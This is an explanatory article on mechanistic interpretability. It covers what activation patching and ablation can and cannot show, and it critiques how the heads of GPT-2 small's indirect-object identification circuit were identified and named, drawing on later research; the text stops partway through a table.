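# Locating a Behaviour in a Neural Network versus Understanding How It Is Computed

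## What activation patching measures and what it leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from an automatic training process. No programmer wrote the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to work it out from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers produced when the network runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

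Most studies begin with localization, the narrower task of finding which components of a network a behaviour depends on. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls causal interventions the gold standard for localization, though they take a lot of computing. But a researcher can show that removing a part destroys an ability without knowing what that part does. More than once, researchers have located a behaviour correctly, named the components for their apparent functions, and then had to narrow or replace the names after further experiments.

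### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are most of the networks in this literature. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one without changing the others in the same layer.

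Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each destination position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. The head "attends to" the positions with large weights. A separate calculation determines what the head copies. It multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and writes the sum into the residual stream at the destination. The weights alone don't show what the head copies. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the last word might attend strongly to "Tower" and copy either something about Paris or only the information that the subject is a building.

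A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It feeds the vector at that position into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit difference between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one is a natural measure of how much more likely the network makes the correct answer.

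### Patching, step by step

In activation patching, an experimenter replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another input and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the same network:

1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The experimenter stores the activations.
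2. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, except that one component's activation comes from the clean run's store.

If the network now leans towards "Paris", the patched component matters for the answer. Researchers can repeat the third run for every head or every MLP layer, which is called a sweep, and they usually plot the results as a grid in which the influential components stand out.

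To compare components they normalise the result. With LD for the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the score is

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. If LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises LD to 2 has a score of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

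A patch that only removes the network's preference for "Rome", without replacing it, brings LD to 0 and scores 0.5. A component can therefore score 0.5 without carrying any information about Paris. Checking whether the patch also raised "Paris" relative to a third city, such as "Berlin", distinguishes this from a component that does carry that information.

The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar subject, as with the Colosseum, with adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on factual questions. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, that peak nearly disappeared. Across different group sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.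 Zhang and Nanda recommend the swap because they suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so that some of the damage has nothing to do with the missing fact. They do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swap gave sharper results.

Ablation works in the opposite direction, starting from a run in which the network succeeds and removing one component's contribution. The experimenter can do this in three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple, but the network may never produce that value by itself. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many inputs, which keeps its typical size but erases whatever varies from input to input. Resampling ablation inserts the component's activation on a randomly chosen input, so the value is always one the network actually produces,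 but it also carries information from that other input.

Restoring a component and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters in the same network. If two heads each supply the right name and either one is enough, restoring one of them in a corrupted run repairs the answer completely, while removing one from a clean run does no harm. If the answer needs both heads, removing either ruins it, but restoring only one has no effect, so a sweep that restores components one at a time would miss both.

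For this reason the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching in a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient. A successful patch shows sufficiency only given what the two prompts share, because the corrupted run on the Colosseum still supplies all of it, including the fact that the next word should be a place. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the way papers report such results. A patch establishes that changing a set of components *S* shifts the output on average. Papers then report that "*S* is *the* mechanism for *B*", although other pathways may shift the output just as well. On this account, a component set is necessary for a specific input if the output on that input would have been different without it.

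### What a sweep leaves open

Suppose a sweep has picked out one MLP layer at the word "Tower". The sweep doesn't show what the layer's activation represents. It could be this particular monument, the city, the country, or something with no short name in English, since any of these could change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". It also doesn't show what transformation the layer performs, such as looking up the city or passing along what an earlier layer had already found. Nor does it explain why the parts together give the right answer, on this prompt and on the others that the network answers correctly.

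A small example shows why more patches of the same kind will not settle such questions. A network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs a XOR b, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. One hidden unit matters for the answer. The unit might hold a, which a later stage combines with b, or it might already hold a XOR b, which the later stage copies to the output. Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs.

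Now suppose we patch the unit's activation from the input (1,0) into a run on (0,0). This sets the unit to 1 whether it holds a or a XOR b. If it holds a, the later stage combines the 1 with b = 0 and the output is 1. If it holds a XOR b, the output is also 1, so the score is perfect in both cases. The outputs differ if the receiving run is on (0,1). If the unit holds a, the later stage combines the patched 1 with b = 1 and the output is 0. If it holds a XOR b, the output is 1.

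| Activation taken from | Inserted into a run on | Output if the unit holds a | Output if the unit holds a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 1 |

When an activation from input (a′, b′) is patched into a run on (a, b), the output is a′ XOR b if the unit holds a, and a′ XOR b′ if it holds a XOR b. The two accounts therefore predict different outputs exactly when the two inputs differ in b. Patching between inputs that differ only in a cannot distinguish the accounts, so what a patch can reveal depends on the choice of input pair. The pair (1,0) and (0,1) can distinguish them, but the networks' unpatched output is 1 on both inputs, so the commonly used normalised score has a denominator of zero. Using this pair requires comparing the raw patched output with what each account predicts. Researchers have since turned this comparison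 into a general test, the interchange intervention.

Even with every pair included, patching this one unit and checking the final output cannot show whether the XOR is computed before the unit or after it. If the unit holds both inputs, for instance as the number 2a + b, and a later stage computes the XOR from that number, every patch gives the output a′ XOR b′, just as it would if the unit held a XOR b. Reading the unit's values would distinguish the two cases, because a unit that holds a XOR b has the same value on (0,0) and (1,1), whereas 2a + b gives 0 and 3.

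The ambiguity also appears in networks trained to compute XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and checked every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates in which every gate's value follows correctly from its inputs. Nobody can repeat such a count on a language model, so it is unknown how far the numbers carry over. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not need a unique explanation.

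### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the same kind of inference on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a close variant ran the Atari Video Game System. Another team had mapped the wiring of the 6502's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, and a simulator built from that map is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time in the simulator and checked whether each game would still start.

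Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. If every transistor was tested, that leaves 385 whose removal stopped one or two games. The number whose removal stopped exactly one game is smaller still. In an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas estimated it at "3% or so", which would be about a hundred transistors.

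It would be wrong to call a member of that group the Donkey Kong transistor, even though the experiment was causal and the effect was specific. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of a full adder, a circuit that adds binary digits. Disabling an adder transistor could stop only Donkey Kong if, of the three games, only Donkey Kong happens to need that digit while it starts up. A fourth game might need it too. The Neuro4ML course notes add that the transistor might matter in the other two games after the opening screen.

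Engineers know that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result, and they can say how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. None of this follows from knowing which games fail when a transistor is removed. Recording the transistors' activity did not reveal it either. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew from the chip's design that none of these transistors was directly related to brightness.

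SelfAwarePatterns objects that the experiment mixes two levels. Donkey Kong is software and the 6502 is general-purpose hardware, so a fair test would look for lost hardware abilities such as adding or storing. Damage to a brain region also often does take away a specific function. This objection has some force as a defence of neuroscience, and it limits the comparison with neural networks, since a trained network has no separate program loaded into it. But it concedes the point about the label. Jonas and Kording themselves say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They and their critic agree that a removal experiment can only be as specific about function as the behaviour the experimenter chose to test.

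### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, which the Donkey Kong label conflates. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The transistor is causally relevant to Donkey Kong, and its role is to add digits. They also distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a component and information that later stages use. An observer can decode brightness from the brightness-tuned transistors, but later stages do not use that information.

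An intervention measures the effect of a component together with the effects of everything that reacts to the change. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region. When experimenters destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect overstated what the region itself contributes. In language models, ablating an attention head can also understate what the head contributes, because later components sometimes make up for part of the damage, a tendency known as self-repair.

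Their remedy is for researchers to state what operation a component supposedly performs before intervening on it. From that claim, they should derive where the effect of a change should appear, which later quantities should move and in which direction, and which should stay the same. For example, the claim that the XOR unit holds a implies that patching in a 1 where there was a 0 raises the output when b is 0 and lowers it when b is 1. A single run can refute this claim.

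Evidence of how the parts' roles fit together has to come from interventions on more than one part. In language models, path patching, which restricts the swap to chosen routes from one component to another, can provide some of it. Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The two results together, but neither alone, indicate that the halves hold the plan in parallel and that each can restore it in the other.

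## The indirect-object circuit and how its heads got their names

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and his two mentions are labelled S1 and S2. The last word of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction, is labelled END.

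"Interpretability in the Wild" generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled in with common first names, places and objects. Half of the patterns put the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John", which becomes ABBA when the answer "Mary" is added), and half put the subject first (BABA). Over 100,000 prompts, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

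These figures compare only two names. The right name received an average probability of 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the network's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran all 9 million prompts that fit the BABA templates and found failures on particular names, notably Lisa, that the average hides.

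Wang and colleagues proposed that the network follows an algorithm with three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove the names that occur more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The algorithm solves the task, but a network could solve it in other ways. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a transformer with one layer and two attention heads learned to solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly. One head adds up information about the names, and the other suppresses the wrong alternatives. Good performance therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 small follows the three steps.

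### Path patching

Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its activation with its average over ABC prompts, which lack the information that the task depends on. These prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", keep the grammar but use three unrelated names. No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.

An earlier version of the ablation averaged over the IOI prompts themselves. The companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* explains that every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still carried the information that a name was repeated. Ablating the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to have little effect.

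Earlier components can influence an attention head through three inputs. The query, a vector from the destination position, and the keys, one vector for each position the head can attend to, determine the attention weights. The values are the vectors it copies. Path patching measures how one head, the sender, affects another component, the receiver, through one of these inputs:

1. Run the network on the IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and store all activations.
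2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender set to its ABC activation and every other head held at its IOI activation. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded one, let everything after it react, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, which excludes any effect that passes through an intermediate head. The MLP layers are recomputed, so an effect that counts as direct may still pass through them.

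Wang and colleagues started with the output as the receiver, found the heads that affect it directly, and then made those heads the receivers. They found 26 heads in seven classes by working backwards this way. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S to the word after S1 |
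| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at S2 that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the word after S1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
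| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are removed |

### Name movers and negative name movers

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with the output as the receiver caused a large drop in the logit difference, which established that the heads are causally relevant. We cannot conclude from the drop alone that they copy names, because a head could raise the score of "Mary" in a way that is specific to these sentences.

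Other measurements support the name "name mover". At the END position, the heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. Over 500 prompts, a head's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much its output raised that name's logit. Wang and colleagues also tested separately whether the heads copy the name they attend to. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the matrix that determines what the head copies, as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of samples in which the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

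The copy score is the strongest of these, because it comes from the head's weights and does not depend on where the head attends in an IOI sentence. In the companion post, the researchers single out the name movers as a class whose role they understand fairly robustly. The evidence covers what these heads do with a name once they attend to it, but not why they attend to Mary rather than John.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so in the intact network these heads push the output away from the right answer. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues recomputed the copy score with the sign of the matrix reversed and got 98% for these heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

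This is good evidence of what the heads write. Wang and colleagues speculate that the network has such heads because they help it "hedge", but they did not test this. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a head that lowers confidence would limit the loss when the network is wrong. The label "negative name mover" describes only the direction of the output, and later work explained head 10.7 differently, as performing copy suppression.

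### S-inhibition heads

Next, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 along this route significantly reduced the logit difference, so these heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. The name "S-inhibition" therefore describes an effect on other heads but doesn't specify what information produces it.

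The four heads attend mostly from END to S2. They could pass on which name to avoid (a token signal) or which place in the sentence to avoid (a position signal). In the original prompts the two always go together. Wang and colleagues separated them by constructing prompts that change one and keep the other. If "When Mary and John went …, John" becomes "When John and Mary went …, John", the repeated name is still John but his first mention has moved. They patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such prompts into the original ones and measured the logit difference:

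| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (avoid S) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (avoid IO) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. In the top right cell, the heads still pass on the correct name to avoid but the wrong position, and the network now gives "John" the higher score.

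So in the second step of the algorithm, the S-inhibition heads mostly steer attention away from the position where the repeated name first appeared, rather than from the name "John" itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the signal encodes the distance between S1 and S2, because adding words before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), though they say their evidence for this is small. They don't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2.

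### The heads that detect repetition

The circuit includes two duplicate token heads and two induction heads because patching them at S2 changed the values that the S-inhibition heads copy. Their attention patterns suggested the names. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after S1, as induction heads do when they attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads rely on previous token heads, and path patching into the induction heads' keys identified two of these, 2.2 and 4.11.

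Wang and colleagues checked these names on sequences of random tokens, which have no sentence structure. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern. The researchers included the remaining three heads in the circuit because they affected the S-inhibition heads' keys, and labelled them "fuzzy" because their attention patterns were less clear. One of them, 0.10, did not show up as a duplicate token head on random tokens.

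The two groups mainly pass on position. Swapping in their outputs from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop that the same swap caused in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name caused less than 8%. So the induction heads in this circuit supply a pointer to S1, whereas induction heads got their name for predicting that a sequence will continue as it did before. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer. For lack of time, they also skipped the checks on the weights that would have fully validated the duplicate token and induction labels.

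The circuit contains no MLP layers. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the task consists of moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but ablating the first reversed the preference for the right name, and ablating all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The network evidently needs its later MLP layers for the task, and the published account does not explain their contribution.

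### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging whether they had found the right set of heads. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after ablating every head outside C.

**Faithfulness** requires that |F(M) − F(C)| be small, meaning the circuit alone performs about as well as the network. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the network's score of 3.56, so papers usually report that the circuit recovers 87% of that score.

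**Completeness** requires that the circuit C and the full network M behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means C with K removed. If a network contains two identical subcircuits and either one is enough for the task, a circuit that includes only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that subcircuit leaves the circuit empty while the network still works using the other.

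**Minimality** requires that every head v in the circuit C make a difference when some set K of other heads is removed, so that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit passed the minimality test in a weak sense, since every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 only moved it from 0.41 to 0.45.

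The circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Wang and colleagues tested only some subsets because there were too many to check. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the network's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

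Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse one. A set of 13 heads that left out the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the whole network, closer than the full circuit did, but it failed the completeness test even on random subsets.

The criteria can also accept components that do nothing useful. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives an example in which node A solves a task alone, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network adds up all three outputs. The two constants cancel, but removing only one of them ruins the answer. The set of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A by itself.

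A different criterion gives a different circuit size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a set of heads as sufficient if replacing its activations with those from another prompt reliably transfers that prompt's answer. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, but two were enough in each of five networks with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their training seed. All six networks solved the task almost perfectly.

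### How far the 87% depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness measurement with small changes to the procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. An experimenter has to choose, among other things, whether to ablate whole heads or only connections between them, what value to insert, and whether to ablate at every word or only at the positions that the hypothesis leaves out. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made all the same choices.

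Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections, but they ablated only whole heads, so heads in the circuit could still communicate along connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, the score rose to nearly 150%, according to their blog post, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The isolated circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the whole network does. Since faithfulness means similarity to the whole network, they count this as a worse result than 87%.

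Other changes also affected the score. Inserting activations from individual ABC prompts instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every word. BABA prompts scored higher than ABBA prompts. The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the published 87%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging 300% and 60% gives 180%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Scores on single prompts varied enormously, with some above 10,000%, so the circuit matches the network on average but often not on a given sentence.

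Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is defined only relative to an ablation method. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input.

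A reader of the blog post objected that a clearly stated question has a correct ablation, and one of the post's writers replied that this was their point. Ablating with averages over ABC prompts preserves the information that the sentence calls for a name. On this reading, the 87% measures only how well these heads, as a group, choose between two names on average when the rest of the network has already supplied the context.

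One of the IOI researchers later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that also replaces activations inside the circuit wherever the hypothesis implies that replacing them should not matter. He reported in a comment under the companion post that the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when MLP layers could act freely on every path, and 22% when the heads inside it could influence one another only directly. The results varied widely between prompts.

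### Why wrong labels can pass

Settling on one ablation method would make the faithfulness score easier to interpret, but it would still not test whether the heads' names describe what they compute. To compute F(C), an experimenter ablates the heads outside the circuit and lets the heads inside it run as usual. No step replaces a head with the operation its name describes. Two researchers who pick the same 26 heads but name them differently will therefore get identical scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

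If Wang and colleagues had concluded that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the repeated name, the three scores would have been the same, even though their own patching experiment shows that this conclusion would be mostly wrong. Similarly, removing both negative name movers raises the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07 whether or not those heads serve to hedge. The researchers acknowledge in their companion post that someone could identify a complete and minimal set of components and still not understand what each one does.

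Wang and colleagues made one prediction that depends on what the algorithm does. If the network finds the answer by discounting repeated names, then repeating the indirect object as well should cause more errors. They put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two names and the part in which John hands something over. The network then scored the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

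These errors support the claim that repetition matters, but any mechanism that discounts repeated names would produce them, so they do not show which heads do what. In these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of Mary, which the original analysis does not cover.

Other researchers have since reused the circuit together with its labels. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it as a test bed, with each head's role fixed in advance. The paper labels head 10.7 a copy-suppression head, the name McDougall and colleagues gave it after Wang and colleagues had called it a negative name mover.

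## What later work changed in the indirect-object labels

Wang and colleagues named most of the 26 heads based on how they behaved on a few sentence templates. Later researchers ran some of the same heads on ordinary text, inferred the roles of others from their weights, and worked out what information each head's output carries. This work left only some of the original names unchanged.

### Negative name movers

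Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the network away from the right name, and Wang and colleagues could only guess at a reason. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and concluded that names are only one case of what it does. They call the mechanism copy suppression, and it has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
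2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

The same thing happens in an IOI prompt. The name movers raise the score of "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" because the network is already predicting it, and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. The head lowers the score of whatever token the network is about to repeat, whether or not that token is correct, which hurts in IOI prompts and helps after "All's fair in love and".

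McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text. They removed the head's effect and sampled from the 5% of completions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the network's predictions. In 80% of the sample, they could see all three steps. A token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

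The weights show the same pattern: for 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. To check the attention step, the researchers gave the head a query made only of the vector that predicts one token, and compared its attention to every possible token. In 95.7% of cases the head attended most to that token. The match was much weaker when they used ordinary token representations for both the query and the tokens it was compared with. This is evidence against the head just matching a token with itself, which was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

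They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. From the contribution of each token it attends to, they kept only the part that lowers that token's logit. They also replaced the contributions of all tokens with their averages, except for the 5% of tokens in the context that the network was predicting most strongly. To score the result, they compared it with replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the output by its average:

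effect explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression kept) / (D with the head averaged out)

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions have moved from those of the intact network. A score of 100% would mean that keeping only copy suppression leaves the predictions unchanged. Head 10.7 scored 76.9% overall, and 88.1% on the 1% of completions where removing it does the most damage.

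Unlike the IOI circuit's faithfulness score, this score can reveal a wrong label, because the experimenters keep only the part of the head that the label describes. It is still lenient about attention because the head keeps its real attention weights. A stricter version, which rebuilt the head's queries from predicted tokens alone, recovered less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when or how strongly the head suppresses a token.

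Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative heads help the network hedge. Head 10.7 does have the effect they guessed at, since removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This doesn't show that training produced the head for that reason. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that it may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, and they treat all their explanations of its origin as speculation.

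The label "negative name mover" was correct on IOI prompts but too narrow for other inputs. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 suppresses the token that followed the current one last time more strongly than any other head in the network, although these sequences contain no people or sentences. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the same analysis of the weights identified two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name on the IOI task.

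### Name movers

The strongest original evidence for the name movers was the copy score, which Wang and colleagues computed from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended this approach to every head in a network and to many operations besides copying names.

Their method, MAPS, describes what a head writes with one large matrix:

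M = E W U

E holds the vector for each input token, W is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and U turns the result into logits. The entry in row s and column t of their product measures how strongly the head raises the logit of token t when it attends to token s. To test for an operation, Elhelo and Geva collected pairs of tokens that express it, such as France and Paris for "country to capital", and counted the share of pairs for which t has one of the highest scores in row s. For copying names, t had to have the highest score. A head counts as implementing the operation if the share reaches 15%.

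MAPS classified all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors, which supports the labels' description of what these heads write. But it also found 21 other heads that copy names. Six are among Wang and colleagues' backup name movers, and the other 15 are outside the circuit's name-moving classes.

To check whether these 15 heads were false alarms, Elhelo and Geva ran them on a short prompt, "This is a document about" followed by a name, and restricted each head's attention to that name. The heads' outputs then had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores from the weights. Without the restriction, the heads' behaviour depended on the prompt. Head 8.11, which has a name-copying score of 0.88 in the weights, copied only 23% of the names on the document prompt but 92% on a prompt with a list of names, each repeated after an arrow.

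Many heads in GPT-2 small can therefore copy names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stand out in IOI prompts because they attend to the right name, and MAPS does not analyse the part of a head that determines where it attends.

Elhelo and Geva also report that each of the five heads implements many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, heads that copy names on the IOI task also map countries to their capitals or languages, and years to the year after. The 15% threshold makes this a weak claim for any single relation, since a head can pass the threshold while failing on most of the pairs. Removal experiments in larger models suggest that the scores identify heads the model relies on for a relation. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, removing the 150 heads with the highest name-copying scores cut accuracy at repeating a name from 100% to 24%. Removing 150 random heads left it at 100%.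 Accuracy on two unrelated tasks stayed at about 90% without the name-copying heads.

### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching that the four S-inhibition heads together pass on two signals, the repeated name and its position. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, examined each head's output separately. Inputs that produce the same activation can't be told apart from it, so they collected the inputs that give a head nearly the same output and looked at what those inputs have in common. For name mover 9.9 on a sentence whose indirect object was Justin, the collected sentences all had Justin as the indirect object but differed in other ways, so the output carries little besides that name.

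The set they wanted is

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ 0.1}

where z is the output under study, f(x) is the head's output on input x, and D is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is small when they point in nearly the same direction. Trying every possible sentence is impractical. Huang and colleagues instead trained a small transformer to generate, from an activation, sentences that might have caused it. They then ran each generated sentence through GPT-2 small and measured D. This check guarantees that the sentences they kept belong to the set. It doesn't guarantee that the small transformer generates every kind of sentence that belongs, and if it misses some, the activation will seem to hold more information than it does.

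Their readings agreed with Wang and colleagues' account for 23 of the 26 heads. These are the results for the S-inhibition heads and for the heads that feed them:

| Head | Original class | What its output carries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 8.6 | S-inhibition | Position of S1 relative to the other name |
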